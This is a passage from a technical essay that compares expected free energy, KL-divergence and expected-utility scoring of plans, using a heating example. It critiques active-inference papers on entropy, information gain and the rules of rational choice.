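The score also depends on the sensor. With the noisy sensor, a plan that is certain to warm the room produces exactly the preferred readings, because the sensor reads "cold" one time in ten even when the room is warm. That plan has zero risk, against 0.092 for a plan that warms the room 80% of the time. If the household then fits a perfect sensor but keeps the same target, the certain plan scores 0.105 and the 80% plan 0.044, so the planner switches to the less reliable plan.

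### When the two scores agree

The two scores rank plans the same way when all plans have the same forecast entropy, as with the thermostat that changes the expected temperature but not its fluctuations. They also rank any two plans the same way if the plan with the higher expected utility has at least as much entropy as the other.

The full expected free energy also equals minus the expected log target when the observations will tell the planner nothing about the hidden state. The ambiguity then equals the entropy of the forecast, so adding it to the risk cancels the entropy. For example, the plan that makes the room certainly warm, seen through the noisy sensor, has a risk of 0, an ambiguity of 0.325 and an expected log target of −0.325. Hafner and colleagues point out that an active inference agent with nothing left to learn ends up seeking its single most preferred input, whereas an agent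 that minimises the divergence still tries to match the whole target.

The other main condition is a very sharp target. Take two plans, and suppose the first has the higher expected utility. From the formula for risk, the first plan also has the lower risk when

β × (E₁[u] − E₂[u]) > H₂ − H₁.

Only the left side grows with β. With n possible outcomes, the entropies lie between 0 and ln n, so the inequality holds for any β greater than ln n divided by the difference in expected utility. For any finite list of plans, there is therefore a β above which the lowest-risk plan also has the highest expected utility.

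How sharp the target has to be depends on the alternatives. With utilities of 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold", these are the values of β at which certain warmth draws level with each of four other plans:

| Alternative plan | β at which the risks are equal | Target for "warm" at that β |
|---|---|---|
| 75% warm | 2.25 | 0.905 |
| 90% warm | 3.25 | 0.963 |
| 99% warm | 5.60 | 0.9963 |
| 99.9% warm | 7.91 | 0.9996 |

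With the original target, where β = 2.20, the 75% plan scores only slightly better than certainty. A target of 0.91 would reverse that ranking. But if the household can set the probability of warmth to any value, no finite β makes certainty the best choice, because the best probability is then equal to the target probability.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) state this limit as Lemma 14 in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They assume that the planner sees the state directly and knows how its actions change the state, and they use the exponential formula with reward in place of utility. As β goes to infinity, every plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the one with the most entropy minimises expected free energy.

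This follows from the formula for risk. Without its constant term, the risk is −H − βE[R], where H is the entropy and R is the reward, so minimising it is the same as maximising βE[R] + H. For large β, the expected reward determines the choice, and the entropy matters only when expected rewards are equal.

Breaking ties by entropy is still a preference, and one that expected utility doesn't include. Suppose there are three readings, "warm", "mild" and "cold", with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. One plan always gives "mild". Another gives "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, so a planner that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. The gamble has ln 2, or 0.693 nats, more entropy, so its risk is lower by 0.693 at every β, and a planner that minimises risk chooses it even in the limit of large β.

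The order of the steps in the lemma also matters. The lemma finds the best plan at each finite β and only then lets β grow, which avoids the infinite scores that come with forbidden outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues sometimes describe the result as one about a target that puts all its probability on the best outcomes, but such a target would bring those infinite scores back. A programmer who wants the planner to behave like an expected utility maximiser should therefore use a large β and not a target with zeros in it.

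Their picture of the limit shows less than it seems to, because the best action in it is the same whether the target is broad or narrow. The picture has a bell-shaped forecast, whose position depends on the action but whose width does not, and a bell-shaped target that narrows to a spike as β grows. Since the forecasts all have the same width, they have the same entropy, and the best action is the one that centres the forecast on the target.

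Da Costa and colleagues also prove a version of the lemma for hidden states and noisy observations, in which the score is the risk over states plus the ambiguity. Ambiguity, like entropy, does not grow with β, so plans are again ranked first by expected reward. Among plans that tie, the best is the one with the highest state entropy minus ambiguity. This version requires exact Bayesian beliefs about the states. It implies that the standard active inference procedure picks an action with the highest expected reward when planning one step ahead, but this result does not extend to longer plans.

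### Evidence objectives and divergence objectives

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) name the two scores. An "evidence objective" maximises the expected log target, and a "divergence objective" minimises the KL divergence from forecast to target. They put KL control in the divergence group and control as inference in the evidence group. Control as inference is a family of reinforcement learning methods that rewards randomness in the agent's actions but not in what it observes.

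Their recipe for turning rewards into a target has a sign error. They make the target proportional to exp(−r), where r is the reward, but they also say that the outcome with the largest reward should be the most desired, so the exponent has to be +r. With the printed sign, a reward of ln 9 for "warm" and 0 for "cold" would give "warm" a target probability of 0.1, and the planner would try to keep the room cold.

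Taking the logarithm of the target C can change which plan scores best, although a footnote in the same paper describes it as a numerical convenience that leaves the best plan unchanged. The footnote is right if each plan has one certain outcome, but the ranking can change when scores are averaged over uncertain outcomes. Suppose the target gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A plan that always produces the second outcome has an average target probability of 0.30, and an even gamble between the first and third has 0.35. Their average logarithms are −1.20 and −1.41, which reverses the order. Choosing ln C over C is therefore part of defining the utility function. With an exponential target, ln C gives back the original utilities, up to scale and a constant, while C gives their exponentials and so favours gambles with a small chance of a high utility.

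To show how the objectives differ, Millidge and colleagues built a target from two bell curves, one with mean 1 and variance 1, the other with mean 4 and variance 0.4. They then let a program freely adjust the means and variances of a forecast that was also made of two bell curves. Under the divergence objective, the forecast matched the target almost exactly. Under the evidence objective, it collapsed into a very narrow spike at the target's highest point.

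That highest point is near 4, because the second curve is narrower and therefore taller. The spike goes there even if the two curves have equal weight and each holds half the target's probability, because its position depends on height rather than probability. Height also depends on the units. If an engineer recorded y = eˣ instead of x and converted the target properly, the highest point would move to x = 0. The KL divergence would stay the same, as it did for minutes and speeds, because the shifts in the expected log target and the entropy cancel. Someone who scores plans over a continuous quantity by the expected log target alone should therefore choose the utility function first and keep it when the units change.

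The program in this experiment could also choose any forecast, which planners usually can't do. A fairer comparison gives the planner three plans: aim for the first peak, aim for the second, or flip a coin to choose between them. If aiming for a peak reproduces that peak's bell curve, the expected log targets are about −2.0, −1.6 and −1.8, so aiming for the second peak scores best under the evidence objective. The risks are about 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so flipping the coin scores best under the divergence objective.

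Millidge and colleagues also rearrange the decomposition to read

expected log target = −KL(Q||C) − H(Q),

and conclude that an evidence objective tries to keep the possible futures narrow. The equation is correct but the conclusion doesn't follow. The KL divergence already contains −H(Q), so the entropy cancels and the expected log target has no preference about it. In the example with "mild" readings, the certain plan and the gamble have the same expected log target, −1.47 with β at ln 9, although their entropies are 0 and 0.693. An evidence objective does often settle on one outcome, as in the experiment, but that is because an average is never higher than its largest member.

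Millidge and colleagues' most interesting claim is that minimising a divergence produces probability matching, a habit seen in people. In experiments where one option pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, many people choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although always choosing the better one would pay more.

Whether minimising the divergence produces probability matching depends on the target. Suppose the person wants a payout with target probability c, and chooses the better option with probability x. The chance of a payout is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. Minimising the divergence makes this chance equal to c where possible. If c is 0.9 or more, the person should choose the better option every time, as an expected utility maximiser would. Matching, where x is 0.9, requires c to be 0.82, and the task gives no reason to choose that number. A target of 0.9 and 0.1 on the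 choices themselves would also produce matching, but it would assume the behaviour the theory is supposed to explain.

Expected free energy belongs to neither group. It is risk plus ambiguity, and ambiguity is never negative for a finite list of observations, so with exact beliefs expected free energy is always an upper bound on the divergence objective. Millidge and colleagues write that it is an upper bound only when the information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations, but that condition is reversed.

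### Utility as the length of a code

johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from data compression. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things, as Morse code does with the letters "e" and "q". The best code for a distribution C uses −log₂ C(o) bits for outcome o. Now take a code that suits a world with a finished house in it. A pile of lumber has a long description in this code and a house has a short one, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

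A plan's average description length, in bits, is minus the expected log target. With the heating target, "warm" takes 0.15 bits and "cold" takes 3.32. The average therefore always falls as the probability of warmth rises, from 0.94 bits for the 75% plan to 0.47 for the 90% plan and 0.15 when warmth is certain.

A utility function can also be converted into a code. Since its zero and unit are arbitrary, one can always rescale it so that its exponentials add up to one. This gives the exponential formula again, with a different code for each β. For any utility function on a finite list of outcomes, maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising average description length.

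This is an equivalence with the expected log target and not with risk. The average length is the entropy of the forecast plus the KL divergence, and minimising the sum is not the same as minimising the second part. johnswentworth says as much, noting that the divergence alone is left when the entropy can't change. (The post prints the divergence with its arguments reversed. The sum works only with KL(Q||C), and the printed order would give certain warmth an infinite score.)

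The post then offers a way to hold the entropy fixed. Suppose a planner can set a variable by flipping a coin or rolling a die. In the modified setup, the flip and the roll both always happen, both results count as part of the outcome, and the planner chooses only which result to copy into the variable. The entropy of this enlarged outcome is the same for either choice.

The heating example shows how this affects the ranking. Suppose the low setting fails whenever there is frost, which is 25% of the time, while the highest setting always works. The outcome is now a pair, the reading and whether there was frost. Let the target for the pair be the old target for the reading multiplied by the actual probability of the weather.

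| What counts as the outcome | Risk of the highest setting | Risk of the low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 0.105 | 0.092 |
| Reading and frost | 0.105 | 0.655 |

The second row equals minus the expected log target. The post uses a uniform target for the extra variables, which adds 0.131 to both numbers in that row and changes nothing else. So any expected utility problem can be turned into one of minimising a KL divergence, but the divergence is over a larger outcome than the one the household cares about.

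A designer can unintentionally change whether the planner prefers a 75% chance of warmth to certain warmth by including the weather in the description of the outcome or leaving it out. If the weather is left out, the cold readings under the low setting count as entropy, which improves that setting's score. If the weather is included, both settings have the same entropy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader of the post, asked about utilities with no maximum, such as the number of paperclips in the world. No description can be shorter than zero bits, so there should be a best possible world, but this utility has none. johnswentworth replied that the exponentials of such a utility add up to infinity, so no proper target distribution exists, though the difference in bits between two outcomes is still defined. A planner can likewise compare plans by βE[u] + H(Q) where these quantities are finite, but the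 score doesn't measure closeness to a distribution.

Another reader, localdeity, objected that the amount of compression is a poor measure of how much is at stake or how hard the work is. Someone who likes three quarters of all possible worlds and hates the rest saves only 0.42 bits by ruling out the hated ones, however terrible they are. Filling the top row of some shelves with heavy rocks compresses the position of the rocks as much as filling the bottom row, but takes more lifting. johnswentworth answered that a small saving correctly shows that the person is easy to satisfy, and that the effort of lifting appears once the description includes the energy and its other uses. Both can be right, because the equivalence concerns which plan ranks first, not the size of the difference between plans.

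The post's aim is to find firmer foundations for the theory of agents than the usual arguments for expected utility, but the equivalence alone doesn't provide them. It takes the expected utility maximiser as given and describes the same choices in other terms, so it gives no new reason to make them and no reason to add entropy to them.

### What a program actually computes

Calling a program's score "expected free energy" does not show which of these objectives it uses. In the main experiments with Kaul and colleagues' recent bat-and-ball agents, for example, the score with that name is minus the expected log target, with no entropy or ambiguity term, so the agents are ordinary expected utility maximisers. To compute the score, the program samples future states under a plan, samples observations from each state, and averages the log target over those observations.

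The omission can change which plan scores better. Suppose the target for the signal has a variance of 0.04, and two plans have bell-shaped forecasts with the same average signal but variances of 0.01 and 0.04. The expected log target is 0.375 nats higher for the first plan. The second plan's forecast has 0.693 nats more entropy, so its risk is 0.318 nats lower.

Kaul and colleagues say they leave out information gain because their agents already know how the ball and bat move and can observe both. In one demonstration, they add an unknown friction to the bat and restore the information gain, and the agent's estimate of the friction moves from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35. The shorter score is also more practical, because averaging ln C over sampled observations requires only the target. Computing risk also requires the probability of each sampled observation under the forecast, which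 is much harder to get from samples when observations are continuous or have many parts.

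## Finding out what the entropy term rewards

A forecast of sensor readings can be spread out because the planner does not yet know the state of the world, in which case it may learn something from a reading, or because the sensor is unreliable. Entropy measures the spread regardless of its cause, so a planner that minimises risk may be seeking information or merely noise.

### Splitting the entropy of the readings

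Bayes' rule separates the two sources. For any state s and reading o that can occur together, Q(o) = A(o|s) × Q(s)/Q(s|o). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging over the joint forecast gives

H(Q(o)) = average of H(A(·|s)) + average of ln( Q(s|o)/Q(s) ).

The first average is the ambiguity and the second is the information gain. For the low-heat plan with the noisy sensor, the entropy is 0.562 nats, made up of 0.345 nats of ambiguity and 0.218 nats of information gain, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

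Risk is minus the expected log target minus this entropy, so

risk = −(expected log target) − (information gain) − ambiguity.

Risk alone therefore rewards ambiguity. Expected free energy adds the ambiguity back, which cancels that reward:

risk + ambiguity = −(expected log target) − (information gain).

The signs are easy to get wrong. Millidge and colleagues leave a minus sign out of the definition of entropy in their paper on information-seeking exploration. An appendix to *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* subtracts the risk over observations where it should add it.

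### Watching a screen

Suppose one of two valves in the heating system is stuck, and the household thinks valve A and valve B are equally likely to be the stuck one. A plan can include looking at a screen that reads "A" or "B". The household prefers neither reading, so the target gives each a probability of one half.

| What the screen shows | Risk | Ambiguity | Sum | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
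| Always "A" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Random flicker | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| The stuck valve, correct 90% of the time | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| The stuck valve, always correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Under risk alone, the flickering screen ties with the perfect signal and ranks above the constant screen. When ambiguity is added to the score, the flickering screen ties with the constant screen, and both rank below the two signals.

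*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes information gain as what remains of expected free energy when one ignores preferences. This holds for the screens, where a uniform target makes the sum of risk and ambiguity equal to 0.693 minus the information gain. In the 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries and colleagues say that removing the risk term also leaves information gain, but this is not true of information about states. Without the risk term, the constant screen would score the same as the perfect signal, because neither has any ambiguity.

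The difference can reverse a choice. In the example from Corva with a sensor that gets noisier away from position 0, the readings have a variance of 3 at position 0 and 7 at position 2. Their entropy is 0.42 nats higher at position 2, so risk alone favours moving there. But the ambiguity is also 0.80 nats higher, so the full score favours staying at position 0 by 0.38 nats, before counting any preference about the readings.

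Corva also cites a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that active inference reduces to KL control if the noise is the same everywhere and actions only shift the average position.

### A coin the planner tosses itself

The ambiguity term removes the reward for chance only in some cases. Suppose a plan tosses a fair coin, and a camera then reports "heads" or "tails". The target is again one half for each. The result is uncertain before the toss, and the camera shows it exactly. The risk and ambiguity are both 0, and the information gain is 0.693, the same as for the perfect signal about the valve.

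The planner will give up a lot of warmth to toss the coin, even though the household learns nothing useful from it. With a perfect room sensor, a plan that tosses the coin and makes the room warm only 43% of the time has a total score of 0.674. A plan that leaves the coin heads up and matches the 90% target for warmth exactly scores 0.693, which is worse. The faulty radiator timer had an advantage for the same reason.

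The reward also depends on how the designer models the coin. If "heads" and "tails" are two hidden states, the reading counts as information. If the model instead has one state, "coin tossed", which produces either reading at random, the randomness is in the sensor rather than the state. The coin then has an ambiguity of 0.693 and gains nothing over a constant reading, even though nothing in the house has changed.

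A designer can avoid this by counting only information about things that were already settled when the plan began. The perfect signal gives 0.693 nats about the present state of the valves, while the coin gives no information of this kind. Some papers add a novelty term, which works similarly for unknown parameters. It is zero for a coin known to be fair, but if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the first toss gives 0.193 nats about the bias. The term rewards this information whether or not anyone needs to know the bias.

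Scoring risk over states makes the coin problem worse. The identity for observations no longer applies, and the entropy in the score is now the entropy of the states, whether or not the planner will observe them. Suppose a plan tosses the coin under a cup and leaves it there, so the camera always reads "covered". With a uniform target over heads and tails, this plan has zero risk and zero ambiguity. Placing the coin heads up under the cup scores 0.693, so the planner prefers the toss even though it will never see the result.

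The 2025 derivation by de Vries and colleagues starts with variational free energy, which measures how well a set of beliefs fits a model, and multiplies the model by three "epistemic priors". Minimising the result is equivalent to minimising the average expected free energy plus a complexity term. One of the priors makes a plan more probable in proportion to exp(H), where H is the entropy of the future states. They interpret this as a preference for keeping the future open and for seeking information, but the coin under the cup has the same entropy and provides no information or new options. The derivation shows that expected free energy can be written as a form of variational free energy, but the reward for entropy is one of its starting assumptions.

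The food-finding simulation in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* also uses risk over states. Two food sources sit in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, and the agent gets a reading of each one at every step. A reading is exact when the agent is at that source and random otherwise. The active inference agents mostly stayed near one source, which the paper attributes to its practical and informational value.

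Part of the agent's attraction to the sources probably has little to do with learning. The two random readings have an ambiguity of 1.386 nats away from both sources and 0.693 nats at a source. The risk term covers only the agent's position and energy, so no entropy from these readings offsets the difference. A plan's score therefore improves by 0.693 nats for each step at a source, even when the agent already knows whether food is there. If risk were computed over observations, with a uniform target over the readings, this advantage would disappear whenever there was nothing to learn.

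### When the planner sees the state directly

If the planner observes the state directly, ambiguity is always zero and expected free energy equals risk. All the entropy then counts in the plan's favour, including entropy caused only by unreliable equipment. Da Costa and colleagues note that when the planner has no preferences, minimising expected free energy becomes a maximum entropy principle over future states.

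Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, gives a formula that makes the effect easy to see, although the paper is about theories of consciousness and its networks take no actions. Each of n on-off units copies the value of one unit, possibly itself, and the copy is correct with probability η. When all units start with the same value and the target is uniform, the expected free energy in bits is

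n × (1 − h(η)),

where h is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability η. For three units, the score is 3 bits with perfect copying, 0.57 with 75% reliability and 0 with 50%. If a planner could choose the reliability under this target, it would choose components that work no better than chance.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, interprets the entropy as the amount of variation the designer allows around the best behaviour. Wei also cites a 2019 study by Lisa Lee and colleagues in which matching a distribution of states improved exploration. But that distribution covered the states an agent visits over whole runs, and an agent can spread it out by travelling widely. The entropy here concerns the next state after a given action. If each action has only one possible result, this entropy is zero for every action and gives the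 planner no reason to explore.

### Random actions and random outcomes

Control as inference and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead reward the entropy of the planner's own choice of action. The planner maximises expected utility plus 1/β times this entropy. For a single choice, the best rule is to take each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). In the household example, the room will be warm with probability 0.75 if the heater runs on low and 0.30 if it is off. With β at ln 9, the household would therefore choose low 73% of the time and off 27% of the time.

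This rule does not favour noisy surroundings. When utility does not depend on which screen the household watches, it chooses the constant and the flickering screen equally often. But the rule's choices do depend on how the designer lists the actions. Adding a second "off" button that does the same thing as the first raises the chance of leaving the heater off from 27% to 43%.

Millidge and colleagues say that action entropy produces only random exploration, which is too slow when there are many possible actions and rewards are rare. Random guesses at a four-digit lock succeed once in 10,000 tries on average, even if the code is written on a note nearby.

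Over many steps, though, action entropy can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful. The maximum occupancy principle, the other method in the food-finding simulation, has no preferences about food. It rewards the entropy of future actions and states, but the simulation gives transition entropy zero weight, so only action entropy counts. An agent that runs out of energy can only stay still and earns no more reward, so it looks for food before that happens. These agents moved between the two food sources and explored more widely than the active inference agents.

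A designer can also keep a KL divergence and reward only action entropy. The method is to use the environment's true probabilities in the target. Let r(a) be the planner's probability of taking action a, p0(a) a default probability and m(o|a) the true probability of reading o after that action. The forecast is r(a)m(o|a), and the target is

C(a,o) = p0(a) × m(o|a) × exp(β × u(o)) / Z,

with one Z for all actions and readings. In the ratio of forecast to target, m(o|a) cancels, which leaves

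KL(Q||C) = KL(r||p0) − βE[u] + ln Z.

With this target, the environment's entropy no longer contributes to the score. The plan that always gives "mild" and the gamble between "warm" and "cold" have the same expected utility, but under the ordinary target the gamble was ahead by 0.693 nats. With this target, always choosing "mild" and always choosing the gamble both score 0.981. Choosing between them at random scores 0.288, because p0 gives each a probability of one half.

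The designer must normalise once, not separately for each action. Separate normalisation gives the "mild" plan a score of 0 and the gamble 0.511, so the planner avoids chance even though its utilities give it no reason to. The forecast must also keep the true probabilities. If a program treats the readings as unknowns to be fitted to the target, it gives the gamble a probability of 0.625, because the calculation then treats a gamble that is taken as likely to turn out well.

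In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) add a term to correct this optimism. They say it keeps the planner from being rewarded for reductions in uncertainty that come only from noise in the environment. As printed, the term equals the entropy of the actions given the previous states, so it cancels the reward for random actions. It removes the optimism about outcomes only if the forecast also keeps the true transition probabilities.

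### The free energy of the expected future

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues ask whether the reward for information follows from the free energy principle. They first extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the most natural way. The result, the "free energy of the future", is the average of

ln Q(s|o) − ln C(o,s),

where C(o,s) is a joint target for observations and states. They split it into a term for preferences and a term that penalises information gain. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain, so they conclude that its reward for exploration is there by construction.

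The conclusion holds, but the penalty depends on how one splits the formula. Elsewhere, the paper uses C(o) × Q(s|o) as the joint target. With that target, Q(s|o) cancels here and leaves minus the expected value of log C(o), which neither rewards nor penalises information. The apparent penalty only offsets an information gain inside the preference term.

Their proposed replacement, the "free energy of the expected future", is the KL divergence from the joint forecast of observations and states to the joint target. They write it as

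average of KL(A(·|s)||C) − (information gain),

where the average is over the predicted states. With the same joint target, Q(s|o) again cancels, and the whole expression equals the risk over observations. The proposal therefore removes the ambiguity term and brings back the reward for noise. The flickering screen and the perfect signal both score zero.

Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the new score equals expected free energy minus the ambiguity. They describe the difference as a further exploratory term, which draws the agent towards states where it is less certain what it will observe. They also say that agents using either score will explore in the same way, but this is not true with the position-dependent sensor. Preferences aside, expected free energy favours the accurate sensor at position 0 by 0.38 nats, while the new score favours the noisy one at position 2 by 0.42 nats.

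The replacement has the advantage of becoming the ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so the planner can use one formula for interpreting the present and planning the future. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) applies it to reinforcement learning and also treats the model's parameters as unknowns. In that setting, being drawn to uncertain observations may help at first, because a poorly trained model is uncertain about anything unfamiliar. But the planner will still be drawn to a truly random screen after the model has learned everything about it.

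### Whether exploration needs a divergence

Millidge and colleagues (2021) go further and claim that only divergence objectives produce information-seeking exploration. Their argument relies on the mistaken claim that an evidence objective, which maximises the expected log target, keeps the range of possible futures narrow. The expected log target is −0.693 for every screen in the table, so this objective neither rewards nor penalises information for its own sake. Minimising risk does not reliably reward information either, since it gives flicker and a perfect signal the same score.

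The main reply is that an expected utility maximiser values information whenever a later choice can use it. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof of this in 1967. Wei uses an equivalent result and credits it to Ronald Howard's 1966 work.

The proof compares choosing an action now with looking at a reading first. Let a* be the best action without the reading. After any reading, the best action is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available. Averaged over the possible readings, looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing a* immediately. It is strictly better unless some single action is best after every possible reading. The argument assumes that looking carries no penalty and changes nothing else, and that the planner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then acts on them.

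In the stuck valve example, suppose the household can work on only one valve, and the room will be warm only if it picks the right one. Without information, the chance of warmth is 0.5. The perfect signal raises it to 1 and the 90% signal to 0.9. The constant screen, the flickering screen and the coin leave it at 0.5. Expected utility therefore values the perfect signal at a 50 percentage point increase in the chance of warmth, and the coin at zero. The information term in expected free energy, with β at ln 9, values both the perfect signal and the coin at 32 points.

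A reading about the right subject can also be useless. If the household is already 95% sure that valve A is stuck, a 90% accurate reading has an information gain of 0.080 nats. But even if the screen shows "B", the probability that valve A is the stuck one is still 68%. The household will work on valve A whatever the screen shows, so an expected utility maximiser would place no value on the reading.

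Control engineers have known for decades that minimising an ordinary cost function can produce exploration. Corva traces this idea to Feldbaum's "dual control", in which a controller steers a system while probing it to learn how to steer it better. In principle, minimising the total expected cost gives the right amount of probing without a separate reward for information. This is hard to compute because the planner has to work out how each possible observation would change its later actions.

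Millidge and colleagues similarly concede in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the best exploration probably requires modeling several connected time steps and the learning process itself. Their scores treat each step separately, so the scores cannot represent the later benefit of what the planner learns now.

The maze experiment by Nuijten and de Vries seems at first to support the claim that exploration needs a separate reward. The agent scores +1 for ending at the right one of two possible goals, −1 for ending at the wrong one, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. A cue reveals the right goal, but consulting it takes a step. Agents without an information term did not seek the cue, while agents with one reached the right goal reliably, as long as their plans let later actions depend on what had happened.

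But expected utility alone gives a good reason to visit the cue. If both goals are equally likely, guessing is worth 0 on average, the safe exit 0.33 and the cue up to 1. The agents without an information term probably ignored the cue because, in this experiment, a plan's later actions can depend on which goal is right even if the plan skips the cue. Such an agent plans as if it will know the answer anyway, so the cue seems worthless. Wei describes the same fault in older planning shortcuts that assume the next state will be fully visible. The experiment shows that an information term can compensate for this assumption, but not that expected utility maximisers lack a reason to explore.

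Information gain is still arguably useful as a low-compute substitute when a planner cannot work out its later choices. Wei proves that the benefit of being able to update beliefs is at most a constant times the square root of the information gain, so a reading with no information gain has no value for later choices. But this is only an upper bound, and a reading with a large information gain may also have no value, as in the coin example.

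Wei also points out that information gain rewards a planner for being uncertain beforehand, because it then has more to learn. A planner can exploit this by creating uncertainty and then removing it, as it does when it tosses the coin and reads it. Wei compares information gain with the "active sensing" objective, which scores the uncertainty that remains after the reading. The perfect signal leaves no uncertainty about the valve, the 90% signal leaves 0.325 nats, and the constant and flickering screens leave 0.693. Tossing the coin and reading it leaves the household as uncertain as before, so the planner gains nothing from it under this objective. A designer would still have to limit which variables count, since breaking both valves would also remove the uncertainty about their condition.

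## Checking the ranking against the rules of rational choice

Decision theorists test a ranking of plans against a few simple rules, and a ranking that breaks one of them needs a good justification. Ranking plans by KL divergence breaks several because of the entropy term. This happens even when the sensor is perfect and expected free energy equals risk, so the failures don't depend on learning.

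### Dominance

One plan dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of quality and more likely to reach some level. People who rank the outcomes in the same order should then agree on the plan, however much they value each outcome. A plan that guarantees warmth dominates one with a 75% chance of warmth, yet the 75% plan has slightly lower risk when the target probability for "warm" is 0.9.

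With two outcomes, this can happen only if some plan gives the better outcome more probability than the target does. With three, it can happen even when the heater is too weak to make the room warm. Suppose the target gives "warm" 0.6, "mild" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1. A plan that always produces "mild" has a risk of 1.204 nats. A plan that produces "mild" 80% of the time and "cold" 20% has a risk of 0.923 nats, so the planner prefers it. The lowest-risk mix of "mild" and "cold" leaves the room cold 25% of the time, because the target gives "cold" a quarter of the two outcomes' combined probability.

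A designer can make the program discard dominated plans before it computes any divergence. This step requires only a list of the outcomes from best to worst. It prevents violations of dominance, but the ranking still violates the other rules.

### Independence

Suppose a household has two equally good radiators, and the target gives each a probability of one half. Always using the same radiator, whether left or right, has a risk of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while flipping a coin to choose between them has a risk of zero. Under the independence axiom, a planner that is indifferent between the radiators must also be indifferent between either radiator and the coin flip, but this scoring rule ranks the coin flip higher.

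The size of this preference for mixing has an exact formula. Let a coin choose a plan with forecast Q₁ with probability λ and one with forecast Q₂ otherwise, so that the overall forecast is M = λQ₁ + (1 − λ)Q₂. The expected log target is linear in the probabilities, so it cancels when one compares the mixture with the average of the two plans:

λKL(Q₁||C) + (1 − λ)KL(Q₂||C) − KL(M||C) = λKL(Q₁||M) + (1 − λ)KL(Q₂||M).

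The right side is never negative, so the KL divergence is convex in the forecast. The right side is zero only if the two forecasts are the same or the coin always picks the same plan. The target does not appear on the right side, so the bonus for mixing, in nats, does not depend on how sharp the target is.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, note that a strict preference for randomising also violates betweenness, a weaker rule than independence. Betweenness requires only that a mixture of two options never be better or worse than both. Theories that drop independence but keep betweenness therefore can't justify the KL score either.

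The planner can also violate the axiom by reversing its preference. With the target of 0.9, it prefers the low setting, which makes the room warm 75% of the time, to a setting that always works. If it then learns that the boiler has a 50% chance of failing, which would leave the room cold under either setting, the chances of warmth fall to 37.5% and 50%, and the risks become 0.817 and 0.511. The planner now prefers the reliable setting, even though the possible failure is the same for both. Reversals like this can make a planner switch plans partway through.

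People violate independence too, but usually in the other direction. In a standard version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing the chances of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so independence requires the same choice in both.

No target can make a KL planner reproduce this pattern. In the first pair, the gamble has 0.50 nats of entropy and the sure payment has none, so the planner chooses the sure payment only if its expected log target is more than 0.50 higher. In the second pair, the 25% chance of $3,000 keeps a quarter of that advantage and also has 0.06 nats more entropy than the alternative. A planner that takes the sure $3,000 will therefore always take the 25% chance of $3,000. If a planner does switch between the pairs, it must reverse the usual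 pattern by taking the gamble in the first and the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second.

### Aiming at a variance

A household that wants a room at 20 °C would normally like the temperature to stay as close to 20 °C as possible. To see which forecasts get the best KL score, let the forecast be normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the target normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

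The average of ln Q under the forecast is −½ ln(2πs²) − ½, because the average squared distance from m is s². The average squared distance from μ is s² + (m − μ)², so the average of ln C is −½ ln(2πσ²) − (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²). Subtracting the second average from the first gives

KL(Q||C) = ln(σ/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²) − ½.

If the mean stays fixed, the slope of this expression in s is s/σ² − 1/s, which is negative when s is below σ and positive when it is above. The score is lowest when the forecast has exactly the target's standard deviation. Here are four plans for a target with mean 20 and standard deviation 2:

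| Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | Chance of 18–22 °C | KL(Q‖C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 68% | 0 |
| 22 | 2 | 48% | 0.500 |
| 20 | 4 | 38% | 0.807 |
| 20 | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.918 |

The precise plan, which keeps the room almost exactly at 20 degrees, ranks last. The planner would even prefer a plan whose average temperature is 2.7 degrees too high or too low. As the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the score grows without limit. Rounding the readings to whole degrees caps the penalty, but a room that always reads 20 would still score 1.62 nats.

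The expected log target alone ranks the precise plan first, 0.97 nats ahead of the plan centred on 22. Its utility function is a negative squared error, which is risk-averse in the economist's sense, meaning that the less variable of two plans with the same average scores higher. The entropy term raises the score of more variable plans, and this effect is the larger one whenever the forecast is narrower than the target.

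Da Costa and colleagues state that minimising risk leads to risk-averse decisions. With normal distributions, this holds only while the forecasts are broader than the target. With money, it can fail completely, for example when the log target rises linearly with the payment, by ln 9 for every $100. A person who used this log target as a utility function would value an even chance of $0 or $100 at $50. The KL planner also adds 0.693 nats for the gamble's entropy, which is worth about $32, so it prefers the gamble to any sure payment below about $82.

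### Risk measures in finance

Financial risk measures that set a firm's required capital, known as monetary risk measures, usually have to meet three conditions:

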